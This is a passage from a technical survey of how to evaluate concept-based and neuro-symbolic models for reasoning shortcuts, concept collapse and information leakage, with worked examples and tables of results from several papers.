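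Even on this task, the bottleneck model's good results depended on including a small *entropy* term in training, which encourages a model to spread its predictions over all the available symbols. Without the term, concept F1 fell to 0.74 and rule F1 to 0.37, but label F1 stayed at 0.98 and so did not reveal the drop. This is consistent with the theorem, because the model trained without the term fitted the data less well, with a test loss of 0.26 against 0.11.

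The second task, MNIST-SumParity, used the same numbers of training and test examples and again included every pair of digits. Only the labels changed, from the sum to whether the sum is odd.

| MNIST-SumParity | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse | Rule F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rule given) | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | – |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| SENN | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
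| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| DPL* | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| bears* | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Deep Symbolic Learning's concept F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.07, while its label F1 hardly changed. Its scores of 0.07, 0.80 and 0.52 match those calculated above for a model that reduces every digit to its parity, so it almost certainly learned to do the same. DPL* has almost the same scores.

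Giving DeepProbLog the correct rule helped only partly, and its concept F1 of 0.43 may be too high. Bortolotti and colleagues describe matching as a step for every model. If they also matched DeepProbLog's concepts, they may have renamed digits whose names the rule had already fixed, which could have raised its score.

SENN's results show why collapse should be reported with a second score. SENN had a collapse of 0.01 and used all ten symbols. If it had also given every image of a digit the same symbol, each digit would have had its own symbol, and matching symbols to digits would have raised its concept F1 to nearly 1. The actual F1 was 0.49, so SENN must have spread images of the same digit over several symbols. Bortolotti and colleagues think SENN probably differs from the other models because its more powerful inference layer can cope with such concepts.

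The third task used CLEVR scenes, in which each object has a shape, colour, material and size. The model had to assign each scene to one of three classes, one of which requires a large cube and a large cylinder. An object detector first cut the objects out of the image. Bortolotti and colleagues report only models that fitted the training data well.

| CLEVR | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse | Rule F1 |
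|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rule given) | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.57 | – |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| DPL* | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

Label scores were nearly perfect, but no model had a concept F1 above 0.25. The rule F1 of 0.01 is surprisingly low, since with three equally common classes, a layer that always gave the same answer would score about 0.17. The learned layers were almost always wrong when given the true concepts, although they classified real scenes correctly using their own concepts. The test covered only 100 random combinations out of tens of millions, so it gives little evidence of which parts of the rules were wrong.

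The tasks are small and use simple images, and each model has only five runs. But the gap between label and concept scores is so large that more runs would be unlikely to close it.

### Simplicity bias

Bortolotti and colleagues attribute these collapses to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to produce simpler functions than people intended. A model that distinguishes only odd from even has to separate two kinds of image and fill in four table cells. To do the task as intended, it would have to separate ten kinds and fill in 100 cells, and its labels would be no more accurate.

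Counting the possible solutions supports this explanation. When a model learns its own table for MNIST-SumParity, an assignment of digits to symbols fits the labels as long as no symbol covers both an even and an odd digit. With ten digits and ten symbols, about 834 million assignments meet this condition, and only 90 of them use just two symbols. If training picked among them at random, it would almost never choose a two-symbol assignment. Yet Deep Symbolic Learning and DPL* each had a collapse of 0.80 with a standard deviation of no more than 0.01, which suggests that all ten runs ended with one.

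A two-symbol reading leaves 96 table cells free, so it fits with 2⁹⁶ different tables, far more than a reading with ten symbols. Counting every combination of reading and table as a separate solution raises the share of two-symbol solutions to about 8 per cent, which is still much too low to explain ten collapses in ten runs by chance.

The strength of the bias depends on the design. The bottleneck model's collapse was 0.66 on the same task, and DeepProbLog's was 0.36.

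A task may allow millions of shortcuts, or unintended solutions, but simplicity bias may lead a given model to learn nearly the same one every time. The number of possible shortcuts is therefore a poor predictor of how many different failures a tester will see.

### Concept labels hidden in the training data

A high concept score shows that a model's symbols are grounded, but not that training on the task grounded them. An early dispute about Sudoku was over this difference. In 2019 Po-Wei Wang and colleagues presented SATNet, a network layer that learns logical rules by approximately solving a satisfiability problem. They trained it together with an image classifier on pictures of partly filled Sudoku grids made from MNIST digits. The combined system solved about 63 per cent of new puzzles, and seemed to have learned both the digits and the rules of Sudoku from solved examples.

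Oscar Chang, Lampros Flokas and Hod Lipson re-examined this result in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2020). They pointed out that the training target was the complete solved grid, including the cells already filled in in the puzzle. For each of those cells, the model received an image of a digit as input and the same digit as a label, so it was trained on concept labels, though no one had described them that way. When Chang and colleagues removed these labels and kept only those for the empty cells, SATNet solved none of the test puzzles.

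The original system had learned rules over concepts that people had labelled, which is a real achievement but a smaller one than finding its own symbols. To test whether a model can find its own symbols, a tester should therefore check whether the labels contain copies of the concept values and, if they do, retrain the model without those copies.

### Comparing several models when there are no annotations

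All three scores need annotations, which are often missing in applications where models learn their own concepts. Marconato and colleagues suggest training several models to high label accuracy and comparing their concepts. Models that fit the data optimally must agree if the task allows no shortcuts, whereas if it allows many, different models will probably find different ones, and their disagreement reveals that the shortcuts exist.

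The tester can measure disagreement by averaging the models' concept probabilities for an image and computing the *entropy* of the average, which is 0 when all the probability is on one value and rises as it spreads out. Suppose two models have learned the XOR of two bits under a written rule, but one has swapped 0 and 1. Given the same image of a bit, one model reads it as 1 and the other as 0, both with complete certainty. The average gives each value a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two values. Each model's own entropy is 0, which would have given the tester no reason to doubt either model alone.

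When the models have also learned their rules, the tester has to match their symbols to each other before comparing the models. Otherwise, two models that differ only in how they number their symbols would seem to have learned entirely different concepts. If one model has ten symbols and another has two, their symbols can't be matched one to one, and at least one of the models has failed to learn the intended concepts.

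Agreement between runs, however, does not prove that the concepts are right. In the five runs of Deep Symbolic Learning on MNIST-SumParity, for example, the only two-symbol reading that fits the labels is odd and even. After matching, the five models would group the images in almost the same way, and a tester without annotations might conclude that the task had determined the symbols. Because of simplicity bias, comparing runs is therefore least reliable where collapse is most likely.

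*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) replaces the concept extractor with an ensemble of extractors trained to differ from each other while still getting the labels right. If the labels determine a concept, the extractors can't differ on it without making mistakes, so their average stays confident. The average becomes uncertain when several readings of a concept fit the labels. In the driving task, it should be confident about green lights but uncertain whether something is a red light or a pedestrian. Users can then see which concepts to distrust, though the method doesn't correct them.

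BEARS assumes people have supplied the rule. To build bears*, Bortolotti and colleagues let the first ensemble member learn both the concepts and the rule, then froze the rule and trained the other members' concept extractors to work with it. Because all members share one rule, the ensemble can reveal other concepts that would fit that rule, but it can't reveal whether a different rule would also fit the data.

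Suppose the first member learns the shortcut "first and not second" on the two-bit task with the pair (0, 1) missing. If that rule is frozen and a single extractor reads both bits, only the correct reading fits the three remaining pairs. All the members will then agree on the correct concepts, but the rule will still be wrong for the missing pair. To detect this, the tester would have to train several complete models, each with its own rule, and compare their answers on combinations missing from the training data.

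### Why separate predictions cannot express the doubt

It would be simpler if a single model reported its own uncertainty. Many neuro-symbolic models cannot do this, because they predict each concept independently:

p(C₁, …, Cₖ | x) = p(C₁ | x) × … × p(Cₖ | x)

This makes the calculations faster but prevents the model from representing some kinds of uncertainty. Marconato and colleagues explain why with the XOR task. Suppose the images show a 1 and a 0, so the label is 1. The correct reading, (1, 0), and the swapped one, (0, 1), are equally consistent with the labels, so a model that reflected this uncertainty would give each a probability of 0.5 and the other two pairs 0.

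A model that predicts the bits separately can come closest by giving each bit an even chance of being 1. Each of the four pairs then has a probability of 0.25, so half the probability is on (0, 0) and (1, 1), which give the wrong label, and training penalizes that. The model can get the label right with certainty only by putting all the probability on one of the two readings, with no evidence for choosing it over the other. According to Marconato and colleagues, Emile van Krieken and co-workers have proved that independence prevents this kind of awareness for most inference layers.

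BEARS avoids the problem even though each of its members predicts every concept independently of the others. If one member assigns probability 1 to (1, 0) and another does the same for (0, 1), their average gives each of those pairs probability 0.5 and the other two pairs zero. NeSyDM, a neuro-symbolic diffusion model by van Krieken and colleagues, avoids it with a single model. It starts with all concepts hidden and reveals them in steps, basing each step on the concepts already revealed. In the XOR example, it can sample the first bit at random and then set the second to the opposite value.

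*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) compares the two methods on a small task with a written rule. The model receives one digit from 0 to 5, and the label records only which of three groups the digit belongs to: {0}, {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}. The labels are enough to learn what a 0 looks like, but not to distinguish 1 from 2, or 3, 4 and 5 from one another. The model should therefore be certain about 0 and divide its probability evenly within the other two groups. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

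| Method | Training epochs | Label accuracy | Calibration error on 0 | Calibration error on 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 4 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.588 |
| BEARS, five models | 20 | 0.997 | 0.007 | 0.102 |
| NeSyDM | 4 | 0.993 | 0.008 | 0.049 |
| NeSyDM | 40 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| Averaging over renamings | 4 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

The ordinary model made confident predictions about digits it had no way to identify. Both methods removed most of this false confidence without lowering label accuracy. But when Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf pushed the BEARS members to disagree more, label accuracy fell to 0.678 and the ensemble became uncertain even about the digit 0.

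The last row is their own method, which averages a single model's probabilities over every renaming that leaves the rule's answers unchanged. If a model gives "1" a probability of 0.9 and "2" a probability of 0.1, swapping the names gives 0.1 and 0.9, and the average is 0.5 each. This method was given the task's exact symmetries, while BEARS and NeSyDM had to learn their uncertainty in training, so its lead is unsurprising.

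The task also has only one concept per input, so it does not test NeSyDM's main advantage, the ability to link several concepts. On a second task based on XOR, NeSyDM failed outright in two of 20 runs. Neither experiment shows much about models that learn their own rules, because both rules were written in advance. Averaging over the symmetries of a learned rule would show which symbols are interchangeable under that rule, but if the rule is wrong, its symmetries may be wrong too.

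### Symbols with no counterpart in people's vocabulary

Every test that uses annotations depends on people knowing which concepts to annotate. Bortolotti and colleagues build this assumption into their theory by giving the learned concepts the same possible values as the true ones. A model with two symbols for ten digits therefore fails their definition of intended semantics, even if its symbols stand for exactly "odd" and "even".

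The scores depend on which list of concepts the tester compares the model against. Against the ten digits, a model that perfectly distinguishes odd from even digits but learns nothing else about them has a concept F1 of 0.07, a collapse of 0.80 and a rule F1 of about 0.52. Against a list containing only "odd" and "even", the same model has a concept F1 of 1, a collapse of 0 and a rule F1 of 1. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first is relevant to someone who wants to reuse the concepts for addition, and the second to someone who wants to know why the model answered "odd".

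Searching for the list of digits that best fits a symbol makes the test too easy to pass. Ten digits can form 1,024 different groups, and any symbol that treats all images of a digit alike matches one of them exactly. A symbol for "2, 3 or 7" would get a perfect score, although most people would hesitate to call it a concept. Researchers have no agreed measure of when a description is natural enough to count as a meaning.

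Other symbols may track something that digit labels don't describe, such as the slant of the handwriting. Images of a 3 would then fall under several symbols, and concept F1 would be as low as if the symbols were random. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to think of slant and label the images for it.

Some invented symbols are easier to check because their meaning follows from something people can calculate or observe. Deep Symbolic Learning formed two internal states for adding long numbers, and a tester could calculate from the true digits when a carry occurs and check whether the states match. DeepSym's categories depend on what happens when a robot acts on an object, so a tester can push a new object and see whether it behaves like the others in its category. Neither check is available when nobody knows the correct rule and the symbols predict only the label. In that case, it remains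 unclear what evidence would show that an invented symbol has a meaning people could share.

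## Testing whether concept scores carry extra information

A concept can be correct for every image and still mislead people, because most models pass on a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Suppose a model must recognise four fruits in photographs using a single concept, "red". It gives cherries a score of 0.9, strawberries 0.8, lemons 0.2 and bananas 0.1. If scores above 0.5 count as "red", the concept is correct every time, but the score also identifies the fruit. Even a linear inference layer can use this, because one weight and one constant per fruit are enough to make each fruit the top answer over its own range of scores. Someone who sees only that the image counts as "red" cannot tell why the model answered "cherry" instead of "strawberry".

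Researchers call this surplus *leakage*, which is information in a predicted concept value that the concept's true value doesn't contain. A model can pass the tests for fidelity and naming and still have leakage. The rule "cherry if the score for 'red' is above 0.85" reproduces the model exactly, and the concept agrees with every annotation. But the score could just as well depend on the stalk as on the colour, though a reader would probably conclude that the model rates cherries as redder than strawberries. Nor is the score the probability that a fruit is red, because then one in five fruits with a score of 0.8 would be some other colour, and here all of them are red.

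### How training produces leakage

*Joint training* adjusts the concept extractor and the inference layer together, to make the following sum as small as possible:

λ · (error in the concepts) + (error in the answers)

λ sets how much the concept error counts. With the usual logarithmic error, lowering the score of a strawberry from 0.9 to 0.8 raises its concept error from 0.11 to 0.22. But the model can then tell strawberries from cherries, which lowers the answer error by up to 0.69 for every red fruit. At λ = 1, leakage therefore clearly lowers the total error. A larger λ reduces this advantage, but the model can still leak information by using a smaller gap between the scores and larger weights in the inference layer.

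Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show the effect on a task with two yes/no concepts and the label "c₁ OR c₂". In a model with separately trained parts that rounds its concepts to 0 or 1, the scores for c₁ lay close to 0 and 1, apart from a group near 0.5 where the model was unsure. With joint training at λ = 1, the scores for c₁ also varied with c₂ and with the answer. At λ = 0.01, they were distributed more like the answer than like c₁. The two true concepts determine this label completely, so extra information could not improve predictions made from correct concepts. Besides weak concept supervision, Parisini and colleagues list as causes concept representations with too much capacity, an incomplete list of concepts, and an inference layer of the wrong form for the task.

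They hold that a model with separately trained parts and rounded concepts cannot leak. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which rounded concepts leaked too, though less. Both can be true, because rounding alone does not stop an extractor from learning to output whatever helps predict the answer. It could, for example, report an unimportant concept wrongly whenever it sees a cherry. Such leakage requires errors, because a 0/1 value that is always correct carries no information beyond the concept itself. The errors would lower concept accuracy, and an ordinary comparison with annotations would reveal them.

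Models that choose one symbol per image, such as Deep Symbolic Learning, can't store extra information in fractional scores, but they may have spare symbols, such as separate ones for a 7 with and without a crossbar. When two symbols share a name, the difference between them affects answers only if their rows or columns in the learned table differ. In that case, the shared name hides a distinction that the model uses.

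### Measuring leakage in bits

For graded scores, the standard measures use *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. H(B), the entropy of B, is the total uncertainty. Parisini and colleagues distinguish leakage about the task from leakage about other concepts, and Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the two measures as follows, with cᵢ for the true value of a concept and ĉᵢ for the predicted one:

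Concept-task leakage: CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Inter-concept leakage: ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) · H(ĉⱼ)))

If the four fruits are equally common, H(y) is 2 bits. Knowing whether a fruit is red narrows four possibilities to two, so the true concept gives 1 bit. The predicted score has a different value for each fruit, so it gives 2 bits. Concept-task leakage is therefore (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, even though the thresholded concept is 100 per cent accurate.

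A second concept, "round", is true of cherries and lemons, and the model correctly predicts it as 0 or 1. In this set of fruits, knowing whether a fruit is red gives no information about whether it is round. The leaky score for "red", however, fully determines whether the fruit is round, so it carries 1 bit more information about roundness than it should. The entropies of the two predictions are 2 bits and 1 bit, so inter-concept leakage is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

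The two kinds of leakage had the same origin in this example, and they seem to occur together in practice. Moreau and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between them in a model that classifies news articles from text and pictures. Concepts that the model detected poorly also had more task leakage. But Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* that accurate concepts can also leak. Their example is a classifier of celebrity photographs whose concept "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team.

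Concept-task leakage compares amounts of information and ignores their content. Suppose a model has learned a symbol without concept labels, and the symbol tracks "round" but a tester has named it "red". Each concept gives 1 bit about the fruit, so the leakage is 0 and the wrong name goes unnoticed. Makonnen and colleagues use a different measure, which does register it:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

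This measure is the information that the predicted concepts add for someone who already knows the true ones. Knowing that a fruit is red leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and the misnamed symbol removes it, so the measure equals 1 bit.

This measure can also miss leakage. In the model with both "red" and "round", the two true concepts already identify the fruit, so the predicted scores can't add any information about it, and the measure is 0 even though the score for "red" is leaky. The measure only detects whether the scores carry information from outside the vocabulary. The tester also needs the measures for individual concepts to check whether each score reflects only the concept it is named after.

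Real scores rarely take only four values, so the tester has to estimate these quantities. Makonnen and colleagues train two classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts alone and one from the true and predicted concepts together, and compare their errors. They tested this on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. In nearly all settings, the estimates fell as they reduced the leakage, but how much and how steadily they fell depended on the classifier. Boosted decision trees were the most reliable. Some estimates were negative, although information cannot be negative. Testers can use the estimates to rank models measured in the same way, but an estimate near zero is weak evidence that a model has no leakage.

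### Tests that compare accuracies

A simpler check is to train a strong classifier on the annotated concept values and treat its accuracy as the ceiling for any model that uses only those concepts. If "red" is the only concept, the best possible classifier recognises half the fruits, so a model that recognises all of them must be using other information. The check is useful only if the list of concepts is incomplete. For "c₁ OR c₂", the ceiling is 100 per cent, so a model could not exceed it even with leakage.

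Debole and colleagues look at concepts that should be of little help. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For the first ℓ concepts, they train one linear classifier on the true values and another on the predicted values, and subtract the F1 score of the first from that of the second to get gap_ℓ. They repeat this for ℓ = 1 up to the number of concepts, k:

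LEAK = (1 / (k · Z)) · Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

Z is 1 minus the average F1 score of the classifiers trained on true values, and dividing by it makes the maximum LEAK score 1. Suppose a model has three concepts, and their classifiers score 0.50, 0.60 and 1.00 with true values and 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 with predicted ones. The gaps are 0.30, 0.30 and −0.05, and the negative gap counts as 0. Z is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, so LEAK is 0.60/(3 × 0.30), or about 0.67. The first concept's classifier scores only 0.50 with true values but 0.80 with predicted ones, so the predictions must contain information beyond that concept.

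The sorting step assumes that a concept's correlation with the label reflects its relevance. In the XOR task, the two bits together determine the answer, but each alone has zero correlation with it, so their order is arbitrary. Linear classifiers can also miss information that a more flexible inference layer would find.

The measures so far show that the scores contain extra information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, a tester can round each score to 1 if it is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, then run the rest of the model. Rounding does not change which concepts the model treats as present, so a large fall in accuracy means that the answer depended on the fractions. The fruit model's accuracy would fall from 100 per cent to 50. A small fall can happen without leakage, because rounding also discards well-founded uncertainty. For example, if three concepts each have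 a 55 per cent chance of being true, treating all three as certain can produce a worse answer.

### The benchmark and the model that bypasses its concepts

These tests can give conflicting results for the same model. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which models sort pictures of cartoon robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents. The type depends on several body parts, most of all on whether the feet are pointy or flat. In one version, the training pictures contain six of ten foot shapes, and the concept list names only those six. Every foot concept is false for two-fifths of the test robots, so testers know what the list is missing.

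They compared an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM) with three variants, all with the same 12 concepts. The *concept embedding model* (CEM) gives each concept two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them in proportion to the score. *ProbCBM* represents each concept as a probability distribution over such lists. *ECBM* trains concept detection and label prediction together on one encoding of the image.

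| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Accuracy | Change with the model's own hard values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6% | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8% | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1% | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0% | −6.0 points |

ECBM has by far the lowest leakage scores. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that its scores are near zero because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Its concept scores contain almost no extra information because they aren't needed to predict the label. A reader can learn about the robot's body from them, but not why the model called it a Glorp. The 6-point loss occurs because supplying hard values makes ECBM switch to predicting from its concepts.

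By contrast, the CBM's scores contain some extra information, but it lost no accuracy when the tester replaced them. Its inference layer learned from true 0/1 values, so that information probably never affects its answers. If the researchers had measured only leakage, they would have ranked the CBM below ECBM, even though, of the two, only the CBM has concepts that explain its answers. The CBM's result also depended on its concept labels. When an automatic system supplied them, replacing the scores lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points.

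CEM and ProbCBM lost the most accuracy. Without any concept corrections, they were about as accurate as the CBM was with its concepts corrected (85.7 per cent), which also suggests that they use information beyond the listed concepts. The loss may understate CEM's leakage, because CEM computes both lists of numbers from each image, and setting a hard value selects between them without removing the information they contain. On the unfamiliar robots, a separate classifier could distinguish pointy from flat feet using CEM's foot concepts with at least 99 per cent accuracy, even though all six concepts were correctly "absent". CEM's own inference layer made little use of this information, because it was encoded differently from what the layer had learned to use for familiar feet.

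The leakage scores come from one training run per model, while the accuracies are averages over ten. The leakage scores are also averaged over concepts, which can hide a very leaky one. The CBM's score of 0.052 could come from 12 slightly leaky concepts, or from 11 with no leakage and one with a leakage of 0.63. The hard-value figures cover only the robots whose answer was likely to change if somebody corrected a concept.

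ECBM's result shows why a tester should trace everything the final answer depends on before measuring any scores. Several designs have a deliberate *bypass*, a path from the image to the inference layer that avoids the named concepts. A Hybrid CBM adds unnamed values to the concepts and passes both to the inference layer. The neural selector in the Concept-based Memory Reasoner is also a bypass because it chooses the rule from the image. A model with a bypass can have perfectly clean concepts and still base most of its answer on information from the bypass.

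### Whether leakage is a defect

The name "concept bottleneck" suggests that only the concepts can pass through. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training never imposes this restriction. It rewards each internal value zⱼ for making its concept cⱼ predictable, so zⱼ has to contain the concept. No part of the training objective penalises zⱼ for containing other things, and in the worst case it could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. A real bottleneck would require

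I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ) = 0

which means that once the true concept is known, the internal value gives no further information about the image. The fruit model violates this, because among red fruits its score still separates cherries from strawberries.

If this argument is right, the architecture alone is not evidence that a model is transparent. Builders would have to train the model to exclude extra information from its concept scores, or measure how much the scores carry. The argument applies to any model that passes on graded values, including neuro-symbolic models whose soft logic layers read scores from a network. It is stronger when a model learns its own concepts, because training then does not even reward the model for encoding the concepts people have in mind.

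Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that models without leakage are often useless, because people can seldom list every concept that matters. If a list for classifying animals omits "scales", a model restricted to that list will fail on reptiles, however well it detects the listed concepts. Formally, I(y; x | c) > 0, which means the image x contains information about the answer y that the true concepts c lack and that an accurate model needs.

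The proposal is to permit *benign leakage*. Each concept's representation should divide into a part c̄ᵢ that stands for the concept and a remainder rᵢ, with r for all the remainders together. Two conditions apply:

- *Sufficiency*: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). The remainders contain everything about the answer that the concepts lack.
- *Localisation*: I(y; c̄ᵢ | rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means all concepts except i. What a concept contributes to the answer stays in its own part.

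In the fruit example with only "red" on the list, the concept leaves 1 bit undetermined. A remainder that records whether the fruit is round supplies that bit and satisfies both conditions. A remainder that records the fruit itself is sufficient but not localised. It makes "red" redundant, so the model could ignore the concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga trained a Hybrid CBM to recognise bird species from 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values, with an extra penalty for wrong answers when all the named concepts are correct. It reached 73.3 per cent accuracy, against 47.6 per cent for a model restricted to the same 22 concepts, and the two models detected the concepts about equally well. On average, they shared 4.31 of their five largest weights for each species, while two runs of the restricted model shared 4.45. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky Hybrid CBM uses concepts much as the restricted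 model does, and that objections to its interpretability cannot be tested until critics define interpretability in measurable terms.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares only the five largest of 522 weights, and many small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The unnamed values must matter a great deal, because they are the obvious source of a gain of about 26 points. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when the concept list is incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse the model's predictions with the correct species. If a model computes its answers from 22 yes/no concepts, those concepts fully explain every answer, including the wrong ones, but they cannot explain the correct species.

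On this defence, explanations from a leaky model are partial but still useful. The defence does not cover leakage when the concept list is complete, as in the "c₁ OR c₂" task, where correct concepts would have been enough. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) also proves that meeting the two conditions, localisation exactly and sufficiency almost exactly, does not guarantee that correcting a concept improves the answer.

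The two positions support different claims about the same model. Parisini and colleagues describe a system that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the score for tumour grade also encodes the spread, a doctor who reads "high grade" as the reason for a recommendation is misinformed about both the concept and the reason. If a separate, unnamed value encodes the spread, "high grade" means what it should, and the builder can truthfully claim that the grade is part of the reason. The doctor would still need to know that the unnamed value exists and how much it contributes, which the builder could show by reporting the model's accuracy with and without it.

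## Testing the model by changing its concepts and its data

Observing a model's outputs cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same output for every available input. Suppose that in a set of dashcam images, every pedestrian stands on a marked crossing and every crossing has a pedestrian on it. A model stops whenever a pedestrian on a crossing appears, and its printed rule is "stop if pedestrian". It would stop at the same images if its inference layer used the concept "crossing" instead, so more images of this kind would not show which concept it uses. Setting "pedestrian" to 0 while leaving "crossing" at 1 would show this, because the car should then drive on if the model follows the printed rule.

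Models with nearly equal scores can also be very different. Parisini and colleagues picked pairs of models with almost the same accuracy on concepts and labels, then replaced every predicted concept value with the true one. The last column shows how much less accurate each model's inference layer is than a layer of the same kind trained separately on true concepts. The weight is how much concept errors count in joint training.

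| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Probabilities, weight 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Unbounded scores, weight 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Unbounded scores, weight 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Unbounded scores, weight 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, weight 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
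| 3dshapes | Probabilities, weight 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

Both 3dshapes models look perfect until somebody sets their concepts by hand. One of them then loses two-thirds of its accuracy.

### Setting a concept to its true value

An *intervention* replaces a concept value and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The tester uses the printed rule to predict the new answer, then changes the value, runs the inference layer and compares its output with the prediction. For example, if the rule gives the parity of the sum of two digits and the images show a 3 and a 4, changing the first digit to 5 should leave the answer "odd", and changing it to 6 should make it "even". If the answer doesn't change when it should under the rule, something other than the named concept is determining it. If the model has learned anonymous symbols, the tester has to name them before intervening.

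When concept scores are graded, the tester must decide which number stands for "true". In a model that passes on unbounded scores, a 1 corresponds to a probability of only 0.73, so the layer that receives it may treat it as weak evidence. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier convention and uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores for models with graded concepts, which keeps the new values within the range the layer normally receives.

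Correcting a concept should change the answer as the rule requires, which may not improve it. Suppose a model must say whether the sum of two digits is odd or even, and it misreads 3 and 4 as 8 and 9. It answers "odd", which is correct because 17 and the true sum, 7, are both odd. Correcting only the first digit gives 3 + 9 = 12, so the answer becomes "even", which is wrong. The rule is correct, and correcting the second digit as well restores the right answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes experiments by Sungbin Shin and co-workers in which correcting some sets of concepts easily repaired a wrong prediction, while correcting others did not repair it at all. The survey attributes this to accidental relationships between concepts that the models learned in training. That may be right, but a correct rule can produce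 a similar pattern, as in the digit example.

Correcting every concept at once avoids the ambiguity. If the layer follows the true rule and the concepts are sufficient for the task, true values should give right answers. In a leaky model, they often make the answers worse. The fruit model, which used a single score for "red" to recognise four fruits, gave cherries 0.9 and strawberries 0.8. If a tester corrects a strawberry's score to its true value of 1, the layer loses the difference it used to tell the two fruits apart and answers "cherry", because 1 is closer to 0.9 than to 0.8.

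Kalampalikis and colleagues measured this effect on small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, which a model had to sort into ten classes. The concepts were broad categories such as "tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so a classifier given the true categories was only 60 per cent accurate. An ordinary concept bottleneck model nevertheless scored 91.2 per cent using its predicted categories, 96.7 per cent of which were correct. As the testers corrected more of its predicted categories, its accuracy fell to about 60 per cent. In a comparison by Moreau and colleagues, their own low-leakage model tolerated true values, while a rival called CT-CBM became less accurate.

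Parisini and colleagues treat a poor result as proof of leakage and a good result as weak evidence against it. But in models that learn concepts without labels, a poor result can have another cause. The parity model with a learned truth table gets about half its answers wrong on true digits because of concept collapse, which can happen even if its scores leak nothing.

Deliberately wrong values are also useful, because a model that is already accurate may gain little from corrections even if it uses its concepts. Reversing the concepts should ruin its answers, and if it doesn't, the answers must come from something else. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tested bird classifiers with both correct and wrong values. Its own design, LDCBM, gained more from correct values and lost more from wrong ones than a concept embedding model did. The paper calls this responsiveness and does not present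 it as a measure of leakage. That caution is justified, since the fruit model would respond strongly to a wrong value for "red" even though its score is leaky.

If changing a model's concepts never changes its answers, this suggests a bypass, which Kalampalikis and colleagues call a side-channel. They note that this happens when nearly all of the model's predictive power comes from the side-channel.

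### Holding out combinations of concepts

Interventions test the inference layer on concept values that a person has chosen. A tester can also test the whole model by leaving some combinations of concept values out of training and testing only on those. Each individual value should still appear in training, so that an unfamiliar value can't explain a wrong answer. A model with the right concepts and the right rule should do about as well on the new combinations as on the old ones.

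Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on MNIST-SumParity using pairs of digits that were both odd, both even, or odd then even. They held out all pairs that were even then odd, so every digit still appeared in both positions during training. In some versions they added concept supervision, which gives the model the true digits in the images, or rule supervision, which feeds true digits to the inference layer and trains it to answer correctly. Rule F1 scores the inference layer's answers when it receives the true digits instead of the model's predictions.

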